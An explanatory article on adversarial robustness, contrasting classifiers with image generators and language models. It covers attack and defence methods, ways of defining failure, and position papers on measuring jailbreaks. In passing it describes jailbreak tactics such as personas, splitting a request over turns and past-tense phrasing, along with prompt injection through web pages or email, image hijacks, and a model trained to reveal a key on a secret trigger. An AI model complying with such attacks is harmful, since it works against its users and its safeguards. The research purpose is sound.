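# Adversarial robustness of generative models compared with classifiers

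## Robustness for classifiers, and what a generative model does differently

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep working properly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers developed the subject mainly on classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "safe" for an email. A generative model, such as an image generator or chatbot, produces a new image, sound or text, usually by sampling, so one input can give many outputs. Researchers have since largely turned to generative models, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Position* (2026), a paper critical of the results so far.

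*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats classifiers and generative models separately. It lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for both, and adds misuse for generative models alone. The classifier literature is richest on evasion attacks, in which the adversary alters the input to a trained model without changing the model.

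### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an adversary has changed slightly so that the classifier's label changes but the true label does not. In the best-known case, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after a change too faint to notice, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with high confidence. The difference between the original input and the changed one is called the adversarial perturbation.

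Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and defined it mathematically. They wrote the classifier as a function *f* from a list of pixel values to one of *k* labels. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that made *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. On every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could barely see.

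Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. A model can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still have no adversarial robustness, which depends on the worst change an adversary could make. Random sampling almost never finds that change. Other networks, including some trained on a different training set, also misclassified some of the perturbed digits, so an adversary may be able to prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

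### Bounding the adversary

The definition needs the clause about the true label because changing a picture can change its correct label. If someone paints over a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, a classifier that returns "dog" is correct. Researchers therefore forbid the adversary from changing what the picture shows. They put this rule in the threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and is allowed to change.

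*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the usual terms. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, while a non-targeted attack tries to produce any wrong label. A white-box adversary has the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box adversary can only observe its outputs.

A single number normally limits how much the adversary may change an image. A digital colour image stores three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Under the most common rule, the adversary can change each value by at most 8, which is 8/255, or about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation δ must then satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. An alternative rule limits the Euclidean length of δ, so the adversary can make large changes to a few pixels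 or small changes to all of them.

The bound is a proxy for "the true label has not changed", and it works only when it is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an adversary who may move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniform grey, and no classifier could do well on that. Even at 8/255, the true label sometimes changes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best classifier, and estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small, so the figure is rough, but it means that a classifier could get a perfect score under this rule only by giving some answers that people reject.

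The bound also leaves out many attacks. Wiyatno and colleagues describe attacks that use specially patterned eyeglasses and altered stop signs, which are not restricted to changes of 8/255. For this reason, Rando and colleagues call robustness within the bound necessary but not sufficient. The bound does give researchers a common problem on which to compare defences.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

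A neural network classifier is trained to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model's output fits the right label badly. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters (how the loss responds to a tiny change in each one) and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

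Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters, *L* the loss and ε the bound. The attacker needs only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value and moves that value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the panda picture ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

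Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small steps matter. The model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is *m*, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε*mn*. This increase grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. CIFAR-10, the standard test set in this literature, has ten classes of 32 by 32 colour images, each with 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight size of, say, 0.1, the total rises by about 9.6, which in a logistic model multiplies the odds of a label by roughly 15,000. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so its average effect is zero.

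Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the argument to apply. Their one-step attack worked well, which supports the hypothesis. But Rando and colleagues say that researchers still do not fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist.

A single step assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the edge of the allowed region. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops that assumption and takes many small steps:

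$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker starts from a random point near the image and moves each value by a small amount α. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed set 𝒮 around the original back into it. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats.

This climb may not reach the highest loss, because the surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended on different peaks of very similar height, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This evidence is experimental and covers particular networks. It also has a known weakness, which is that a defence can spoil the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. This is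 called gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues report that several defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 relied on it, and that other researchers got round them shortly after the acceptance decision. An attack can therefore fail either because the model is robust or because the search was poor. Only a certificate, which is a proof or statistical bound that no allowed perturbation causes more than a stated failure, can establish which explanation is correct.

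### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The most widely studied defence takes the attack into the training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean digits and one-step adversarial ones, and its error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the bound is large, networks trained this way have no robustness against PGD. The network fits the narrow family of perturbations that the one-step method produces and stays open to the rest. Their remedy was to begin from the guarantee they wanted:

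$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this objective, (*x*, *y*) is an image and its correct label, and δ is a perturbation from the allowed set 𝒮, for instance every δ with no entry above 8/255 in magnitude. The inner "max" is the attack, which finds the δ that makes the loss *L* as large as possible. 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over 𝒟, the distribution of labelled images (in practice, the training set). The outer "min" is the defence, which finds the parameters θ that make the average as small as possible. The label *y* is the same for every δ, so the training aims at invariance, meaning that the output should not change when the input is perturbed.

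Training alternates between the two halves. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, replaces each image with its perturbed version while keeping the original label, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, an update computed at the worst δ also reduces the worst-case loss under suitable conditions. These conditions do not hold exactly in practice, because networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

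Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per iteration as standard training. It also needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy on clean images drops to 0.00% when an adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. RobustBench uses a stronger test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that a badly tuned attack can't make a defence look stronger than it is. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks as two improved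 versions of PGD, a method that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

By that test, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of the whole leaderboard, gets 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of clean ones right. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right, but some of that gap reflects the choice of network. On average, robust models had clean accuracy 12 percentage points below that of the best undefended model, but only 7.6 points below that of undefended models with the same or a similar architecture. Scale alone seems unlikely to solve the robustness problem, even for CIFAR-10's tiny images and ten labels. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on attacked images with 300 million synthetic training images, and extrapolated that matching human performance of about 90% would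 take some 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

### How generative models produce their outputs

Three kinds of generative model matter for what follows, and an adversary can get at each of them in a different place.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean and a spread for each entry of a latent code, a list of numbers much shorter than the image. The program draws a code *z* at random from that distribution, and the decoder turns *z* back into an image. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the original image and penalises it when the distribution of codes differs from a standard bell curve. This penalty makes the system generative, because anyone can draw a new *z* from the bell curve and decode it into an image that was never in the training set.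 An adversary can alter the image before it enters the encoder, or alter the code itself.

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, a program takes a clean image *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise ε (the symbol no longer stands for a bound) to give

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where the step number *t* sets the proportions. At low *t* the factor ᾱₜ is close to 1 and the picture is nearly intact; at the highest *t* it is close to 0 and almost nothing but noise is left. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and usually a text prompt as well, and its loss is the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise the program really added. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats this over some tens or hundreds of steps. A different starting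 noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

Many image generators combine the two designs. The original Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, denoises the latent code of an autoencoder, which represents a 512 by 512 pixel image with 16,384 numbers. After denoising, the decoder expands the result into an image.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt *x* and the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. The sampler draws one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) is therefore a product:

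$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

When a language model generates text, each step resembles classification, with the vocabulary as the labels. But there is seldom one correct next token, and each sampled token becomes part of the next input, so a small early difference can change the rest of the text.

### Discrete and continuous outputs

Roughly speaking, classifiers have discrete outputs and generative models have continuous ones. A stored image is strictly discrete, since each value is one of 256 whole numbers, but it is continuous for practical purposes. The steps are so fine that an attacker can treat the values as real numbers, follow the gradient and round off at the end. Latent codes are also continuous in practice, since they are real numbers up to the precision of the computer.

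Text is discrete, so a user cannot type anything halfway between "cat" and "dog". The number of possible texts is still vast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. The probabilities over those texts do vary continuously, because the network turns each token into a list of real numbers, and a slight change in those numbers, or in the network's parameters, slightly changes the probability of every text. A gradient therefore exists, but it points to places between tokens, which an adversary who can only type cannot reach.

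A text-to-image generator takes discrete text and produces an effectively continuous image, while a chatbot that accepts photographs can take an effectively continuous input and produce discrete text. How easily an attacker can use gradients depends mostly on the input, and what counts as a successful attack depends on the output.

An image generator has far more possible outputs than a classifier. A CIFAR-10 classifier returns one of ten labels, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers, and the number of distinct images of that size has about 1.9 million digits. A classifier's label changes only when a perturbation moves the input across a decision boundary. With a generative model, nearly any perturbation changes some of the numbers in the image a little, and no abrupt change marks the point where the image goes from slightly different to wrong.

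### Four things a classifier's defender takes for granted

A classifier's defender has a correct label, a bound on the input change, a loss for the attacker to maximise and a score to report. The first three appear in the min-max formula.

Each CIFAR-10 image has one correct label, *y*, and an attack succeeds when the classifier returns any other label. For an image generator given the prompt "a harbour at dusk", countless pictures would be acceptable, and two runs produce different ones even without an adversary, so image generation lacks an equally clear definition of failure.

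𝒮 denotes the bounded change to the input. The bound makes sense for a classifier because its error is always relative to the original picture. It still applies when an adversary alters a photograph before a generator processes it, but Rando and colleagues find that it mostly does not apply to language models. If harmful text counts as a failure whatever the prompt was, there is no original input to stay close to, and researchers let the adversary type anything. Some also let the adversary retrain the model, which would have been pointless in the classifier setting because the adversary could simply train the classifier to be wrong.

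Training a classifier lowers a loss *L*, and an attacker can raise that same loss by following its gradient with respect to the pixels. A diffusion model's training loss measures error in predicted noise, and an attacker cannot tell from a large error whether the finished picture will be the one they want. Attackers of language models use substitute objectives, such as the probability that the reply opens with an agreeable phrase. Rando and colleagues describe the search for a good prompt as inefficient and close to random, because prompts consist of tokens.

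To evaluate a classifier's defence, researchers count correct labels on a fixed test set, once on clean images and once under attack. For a generative model, a person, a classifier or another language model has to judge each output. Performance on clean inputs is also harder to measure. A chatbot that refuses every request never produces harmful text, so researchers must also check that a defended model is still useful, and no fixed test set covers the open-ended range of tasks people might give it.

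## Deciding what counts as a failure

An attack on a classifier *f* succeeds when *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *x* is an input that *f* classifies correctly and *x*′ is the adversary's altered version. The same test is useless for an image generator *G*, because *G*(*x*′) ≠ *G*(*x*) holds for nearly every *x*′, harmful or not.

The inequality works for classifiers because it stands in for a mistake by the model. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a mistake as a difference between the model's output and that of an oracle, an ideal model that is always right. A malicious program stays malicious however its author disguises it, so the oracle's answer is known. But a sentence has many good translations, and nobody has a full list of them. Researchers working on text have therefore used substitutes for the oracle, and Henderson and colleagues found little agreement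 among them. Some counted an attack as successful when a chosen word appeared in the output, others when the new output shared no words with the old one, and others when a standard translation score fell far enough.

Most definitions of failure for generative models use one of four criteria: the output changes too much, it matches the adversary's target, it has a forbidden property, or the distribution of outputs shifts.

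### The output moves too far

The most direct replacement for "the label changed" is a distance with a threshold:

$$d_{\text{out}}\big(G(x),\,G(x')\big) > \tau$$

Here *d*ₒᵤₜ measures how far apart two outputs are, and τ is the largest acceptable difference. If *d*ₒᵤₜ is 1 for two different labels and 0 for the same label, any τ between 0 and 1 gives back the classifier's test. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, build their general definition of robustness on the largest distance an adversary can cause:

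$$R(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(G(x),\,G(x')\big)$$

𝒞(*x*) is the set of inputs the adversary may use. A certificate gives an upper bound on *R*(*x*), and any attack gives a lower bound because it shows one distance the adversary can reach.

A fixed threshold τ applies equally to a tiny change to the input and a complete rewrite. Henderson and colleagues therefore divide the change in the output by the change in the input and call the ratio adversarial gain. They tested it on a model that shortens news sentences to headlines, measuring both changes with InferSent, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The average gain was 134.62 for attacked pairs, compared with a baseline of 2.17 for pairs of ordinary, unaltered sentences.

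Their examples also show a flaw in the definition. Given a sentence about the leading scorers in the Bundesliga "after saturday's third-round games", the model wrote "games standings". When the adversary replaced "games" with "periods", it wrote "Scorers after third-round period". The two headlines share no words and the gain is 9.5, well above normal, but the new headline describes the sentence at least as well as the old one. A distance measures only how much the output changed, not whether it got worse, so a generator that returns the same grey square for every input would count as perfectly robust.

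The ratio also depends on how well the encoder represents the input. In another example, the adversary changed "hamas-led government" to "gaza-israel government". The gain was about 4,700, mostly because the denominator, the InferSent distance between the two inputs, was close to zero (it rounded to 0.00). Cases like this probably account for part of the high average.

### Distances that disagree

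For images, the oldest choice of *d*ₒᵤₜ is the difference between pixel values. Researchers usually report it as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the average squared difference on a logarithmic scale, with higher values for closer images. PSNR doesn't depend on where the differences are. In a 512 by 512 image, adding 8 to every value gives the same PSNR, about 30 decibels, as adding 64 to every value inside one 64 by 64 patch. The first change makes the whole picture slightly brighter, while the second alters an area large enough to contain a face or a number plate.

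An output can look perfect and still have the wrong content. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, inspected 552 images that neural networks had compressed and then reconstructed. In one, the digits 2264-7668 came back as 2254-7664, sharp and easy to read. In another, a car's lit brake lights appeared unlit. An ordinary JPEG file of the same size made the digits hard to read, so a viewer would know not to trust them. These errors occurred without an adversary, but an adversary would gain a lot from errors that viewers can't see.

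*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a slightly blurred image of a cyclist, which can score badly on PSNR, a pixel-level metric, although a recognition network still finds the same object and scene. An image with an accurate background but a missing object can score well on a pixel-level metric even though its meaning has changed.

Perceptual distances were meant to close this gap. The best known, LPIPS, passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the internal activations layer by layer. But LPIPS can rank images differently from older measures and from people. *Hallucination Score* (2025) shows two enlargements of the same photograph, one of which scores better on LPIPS and the other on SSIM, a measure of local structure.

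Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, measured the disagreement on a larger scale. They shrank 90 photographs to 128 by 128 pixels and had six generative models restore them to 512 by 512. The models had to invent detail to do this. 200 people rated how far each of the 540 results had changed the content of the original, ignoring differences in sharpness or noise alone. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranks the results in the same order as the raters, and 0 would mean no relation.

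| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixel values | 0.162 |
| SSIM | Local structure | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | Activations in a recognition network | 0.083 |
| CLIP | Summary vectors from a network trained on images and captions | 0.282 |
| VHA | Answers to questions about each image's content | 0.618 |

VHA uses a model that handles both images and text. The model writes questions and answers about each picture, then checks how likely the same answers are given the other picture. Questions about the original detect lost content, and questions about the new image detect invented content. In one example, PSNR gave a better score to a version in which a building had become a rock formation. Ryou and colleagues designed both VHA and the test, and all the images came from one task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the gap between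 0.083 and 0.618 is large enough to matter when choosing a distance.

Measures of meaning also miss some differences between images. *DiffSim* (2024) points out that CLIP reduces an image to 768 numbers, which reflect what kind of thing it shows more than the fine details of its appearance. CLIP would probably rate two signs as nearly identical if only their phone numbers differed.

Asking people directly does not settle the threshold. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, showed 45 participants a scene and then, for a fifth of a second, either the same scene or a generated version of it. PSNR did not predict which generated versions people accepted as the same. DreamSim, a measure fitted to human judgements, did better, but a regression on a set of image features explained only 3.9% of the variation in the answers. In a follow-up with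 the same generator, people accepted 54.5% of the generated images, up from 29.4%. Raina and colleagues think that some obviously poor images in the follow-up lowered people's standards. If so, a τ taken from human judgements depends on which other images the judges saw.

*CLPIPS* (2026) similarly points out that LPIPS gives everyone the same similarity score, whether they care about colour, composition or content. Choosing *d*ₒᵤₜ therefore means deciding which changes matter. For a classifier, whoever chose the labels has already made that decision.

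### The output lands on the adversary's target

An adversary often wants one particular result. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending each other the latent codes of an autoencoder instead of full images. The adversary puts a picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes it and sends its code, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into a request to pay money into the adversary's bank account. They define the attack as an optimisation problem:

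$$\min_{x'} L(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Oracle}\big(G(x')\big) = y_t$$

*L* measures the size of the change to the input, *y*ₜ is the kind of output the adversary wants, and the oracle decides whether the output is of that kind. The adversary looks for the smallest change that produces such an output. Harmless changes in the output therefore do not count as failures.

Counting only outputs that show the attacker's target digit leaves out real damage. Kos and colleagues therefore report two success rates, one for outputs that show the target digit and one for outputs that show any wrong digit. When they used one method to try to turn handwritten digits into a 4, many of the outputs looked like a 5. Those attempts count as failures under the first rate, even though the receiver still gets the wrong digit.

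The oracle is also a weak point because in practice it is another classifier, which an adversary can fool without changing what the generator produces. In one experiment, Kos and colleagues attacked a classifier that read the latent code. It labelled every attacked digit as the target, but many of the decoded images did not show the target. They got a better estimate of the attack's success rate by passing the decoded image back through the encoder and classifying the new latent code.

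Finally, an output can match the target even when the model has made no mistake. Henderson and colleagues cite an attack meant to make a translation system produce the German for "dog sits". The attack changed "a toddler is cooking with another person" into a sentence about a dog sitting with another person, and the system translated it correctly. Similarly, two of twelve attacked house-number inputs in Kos and colleagues' work already looked like the target digit to a person. Defining failure as matching a target therefore requires a limit on how the attack can change the input, for the same reason that defining a classifier's failure does.

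For text, the target can be an exact string. *Image Hijacks* (2023) describes altered photographs that steer a chatbot, and in one test, an attack succeeds only if the reply matches a chosen sentence character for character, ignoring spaces at either end. Anyone who checks the result will get the same answer. But a reply with one word changed counts as a failed attack even if it would deceive the reader just as well.

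### The output has a forbidden property

Some outputs are unacceptable wherever they come from, such as working instructions for a bomb. Let *h*(*y*) equal 1 if output *y* has the forbidden property and 0 otherwise. The model fails if

$$h\big(G(x')\big) = 1 \quad \text{for some } x'$$

Researchers usually define a jailbreak as a prompt that gets a language model past its safeguards. This definition doesn't include an original input, a distance from that input or a target.

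The difficulty now lies in defining *h*, the test for whether an output counts as a failure. If the failure is producing slurs, *h* can be little more than a word list. "Harmful content" has no formal definition, and the usual solution is to ask another language model to decide, which Rando and colleagues describe as circular. These judges also make errors. People cannot always decide either, since only an expert can tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

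Even a clearly defined property can be the wrong one to test for a given model. Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a robustness failure, although some models are not explicitly constrained against it and will do it when asked normally. A low score for such a model reflects a design choice rather than the effect of an attack.

A list of forbidden properties also misses any failure that isn't on it. For example, a phone number with two wrong digits looks like any other phone number, so no one can detect the error from the output alone.

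### The distribution of outputs shifts

Because a generative model samples, its full response to an input is a probability distribution. An adversary can change that distribution without producing a single output that anyone would object to. This gives a fourth definition:

$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x')\big) > \tau$$

*p*(· | *x*) is the distribution of outputs for input *x*, and *D* measures the difference between two distributions. A simple choice is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose an image generator asked for "a portrait of a doctor" shows women in half of its pictures, and an altered prompt reduces this to one in ten. Each portrait is a perfectly good portrait of a doctor. Only the proportions have changed, by a total variation of 0.4. (Whether the new proportions are unfair is a separate question, which needs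 its own criteria.)

Distances between single images cannot detect such a shift. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) distinguishes LPIPS and DreamSim, which compare two images, from FID (the Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares two sets of images and needs many samples. It also suggests checking whether a distance between single images places two pieces of the same original texture closer to each other than either is to a generated imitation. DreamSim passed this check most consistently. A distance that fails it cannot separate an adversary's effect from the ordinary variation between samples.

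A distributional definition averages over outputs, so it can understate a rare but serious failure. If an attack makes a chatbot reveal a password in one reply out of a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, the total variation is only 0.001, but an adversary who can ask a thousand times will probably get the password. A large shift may also be harmless, for instance if every image generated from the prompt "harbour at dusk" now includes a lighthouse.

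### Whether the standard depends on the input

If an autoencoder turns a photograph of a cat into a picture of a dog, the output is wrong only because the input was a cat. Rando and colleagues call this kind of safety property input-dependent, and it is the reason for limits on the size of a perturbation, such as 8/255.

Some outputs, such as bomb-making instructions, are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so there is no obvious bound to place on the prompt. This also weakens a useful check on experiments. An adversary with no limit on the input can always beat an image classifier by replacing the picture, so Schwinn and colleagues explain that a defence which survives an unlimited attack points to a faulty evaluation. With language models, unlimited attacks often fail unless people put in considerable manual work, so a defence's survival is only weak evidence that the evaluation was faulty.

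Some researchers think input-independent properties should be easier to protect. An image classifier has to label guacamole "guacamole" but never give that label to a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms. A user can split a harmful request into innocent questions and combine the answers. No single reply is forbidden, so a test *h* applied to one reply at a time detects no failure.

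The distinction between the two kinds of property is also imprecise. If a user types out a harmful text and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the output has the forbidden property, but Rando and colleagues consider the attack trivial because it reveals no new weakness. A definition that excludes this attack has to depend on the input as well as the output.

Prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant will read, is a mixed case. The standard depends on the input, since sending an email is right if the user asked for it and wrong if the instruction came from the web page. But limiting the size of the change would make no sense, because the adversary may write the whole page. The right action depends on who has the authority to give instructions. Limiting the adversary to small changes is the natural solution when the adversary controls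 the same part of the input that determines the right answer, as with a photograph of a cat.

### The argument that the problems have become too vague

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones, and that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. They support this with six case studies, including jailbreaks and prompt injection.

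Machine unlearning, the removal of something a model has learned, is perhaps the clearest example of a definition that has become less precise. It used to mean removing one training example so that the resulting model could not be distinguished from one that had never seen it. That goal is precise, and exact methods exist. For language models, researchers want to remove whole topics, such as the Harry Potter books or knowledge useful for biological weapons. A model may have learned the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia articles, so there is no particular set of examples to remove. Knowledge about biological weapons also overlaps with ordinary biology.

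They point out that the problem is hard to solve because people still find worse failures than automated attacks do, by giving the model a persona or spreading a request over several turns. Adversarial training needs an automatic search for the worst case, and without one developers mostly train against attacks they already know. They add that evaluation is hard too, because companies change their models without notice and a researcher may be unable to repeat last month's experiment.

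The argument about definitions is the strongest of the three, but it applies less to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues themselves say that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, because a researcher can check directly whether, for example, the assistant sent an email. Their claim about progress is harder to assess. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average but say that worst-case robustness has barely improved. If evaluations are as unreliable as they argue, it is hard to be sure of that too.

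A clear definition of failure has not been enough to make classifiers robust. After more than a decade of work on a well-specified problem, the best CIFAR-10 classifier still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong. But the definition does let researchers measure that error rate, reproduce each other's results and try to improve on them.

### What a narrow proxy gains and what it leaves out

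Schwinn and colleagues see much the same problem. In their view, jailbreak studies mix the question of what a model ought to do with the question of whether an adversary can stop it from doing that. They want researchers to study the second question on small problems where the first has an obvious answer. They propose datasets about one narrow behaviour, such as following explicit instructions to use slurs, so that detecting a failure no longer requires a judgement about harm. They also want researchers to prefer open models and shared leaderboards to the latest commercial systems.

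Their most interesting proposal is to train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The attacker has to make the model reveal the key, and researchers can check for success by comparing two strings. They also know that a successful prompt exists, because they trained the model to respond to the trigger, so a failed attack can only mean that the search was poor.

It is less clear that skill at this task would carry over to real models. If the trigger were ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, and an attack would need some information from the model's probabilities to guide its search. A real chatbot has no single secret trigger and may fail on many different prompts, including some that a person can think of in a minute.

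Schwinn and colleagues raise this objection themselves, calling it the reality gap. They cite work in which people got harmful answers from most leading models by phrasing the request in the past tense or asking politely. Automated attacks had not found these weaknesses. Defences that did well against small pixel changes have also failed against simple colour changes. Commercial chatbots also have filters and monitoring, which tests of the model alone leave out.

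A different risk appears when the attacker optimises the proxy directly. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest measuring the probability of an affirmative reply to a harmful request. *Image Hijacks* reports that, late in training on that kind of objective, the altered images made the chatbot agree to explain how to build a bomb and then provide no useful information. The attack did very well on the proxy but failed at its purpose. Similarly, the attack in Kos and colleagues' experiment fooled the classifier every time, but many of the images were still wrong for the adversary's purpose.

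These failures affect some proxies more than others. In the hidden-key task, the adversary's only goal is to get the key, so any attack that reveals it has succeeded. But an agreeable opening phrase is only a proxy for the harmful content expected to follow, and someone still has to check whether that content appears.

The two position papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Schwinn and colleagues describe the other paper as complementary to theirs, and Rando and colleagues also recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems when the aim is scientific understanding. Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether they have that aim or are demonstrating a real security problem. They think a fuzzy definition can be good enough for a demonstration if the harm is plain. The two groups still differ on how much progress to expect. Schwinn and colleagues assume that automated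 attacks are weak mainly because the search algorithms are weak, and that simple benchmarks can lead to better algorithms. The past-tense requests are evidence against this assumption, since people found them by trying a different kind of prompt. But Schwinn and colleagues also cite attacks that reached success rates near 100% by combining human-written prompts with automated search, so better search may still help once a person has supplied the idea.

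## Whether a high-dimensional output makes a model more fragile

Whether an image generator is more fragile than a classifier depends on how the change caused by a perturbation spreads over the output, and on whether the adversary needs a particular result or will settle for any damage. A small perturbation may change each of the hundreds of thousands of numbers in a generated image only slightly, whereas any change to a classifier's correct label makes it wrong.

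### The margin around a label

A classifier gives each label a score and returns the label with the highest one. Suppose the top score leads the second by 2.0, and this lead, called the margin, changes by at most 4 for each unit of change in the input (measured as Euclidean length). To change the label, an adversary has to close the gap, which takes a perturbation of length at least 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. Any smaller perturbation alters the scores but leaves the label alone. In general, the label is safe whenever

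$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\text{margin}}{L}$$

where *L* is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change.

A generator with the same sensitivity has no such safe zone, because it never rounds its output to a label. A perturbation of length 0.5 can move the output by 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, and a smaller one by proportionally less. If the 2.0 spreads evenly over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour image, each value changes by 2.0 / √786,432, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody would see this change, which is roughly half the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. If the same 2.0 falls on only 100 values, each changes by 0.2, and a patch of about six by six pixels looks visibly different.

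A threshold on acceptable output changes would give the generator a safe zone too. With a threshold of 1.0, every perturbation shorter than 0.25 would count as harmless. But the invisible change and the visible patch would both count as failures, since each has length 2.0.

Margins also tend to be small. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit on how robust any classifier can be if its images come from a smooth generator. The generator turns *d* random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into an image, and has Lipschitz constant *L*. Provided no label covers more than half of the images, over 80% of them lie within 2*L* of an image that the classifier labels differently. A typical image, suitably scaled, has length about √*d*, so with *L* = 1 and *d* = 10,000, a change of about 2% of the image's length is enough. The proof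 relies on the fact that, in many dimensions, most of a normal distribution lies close to any boundary that divides it into sizeable parts.

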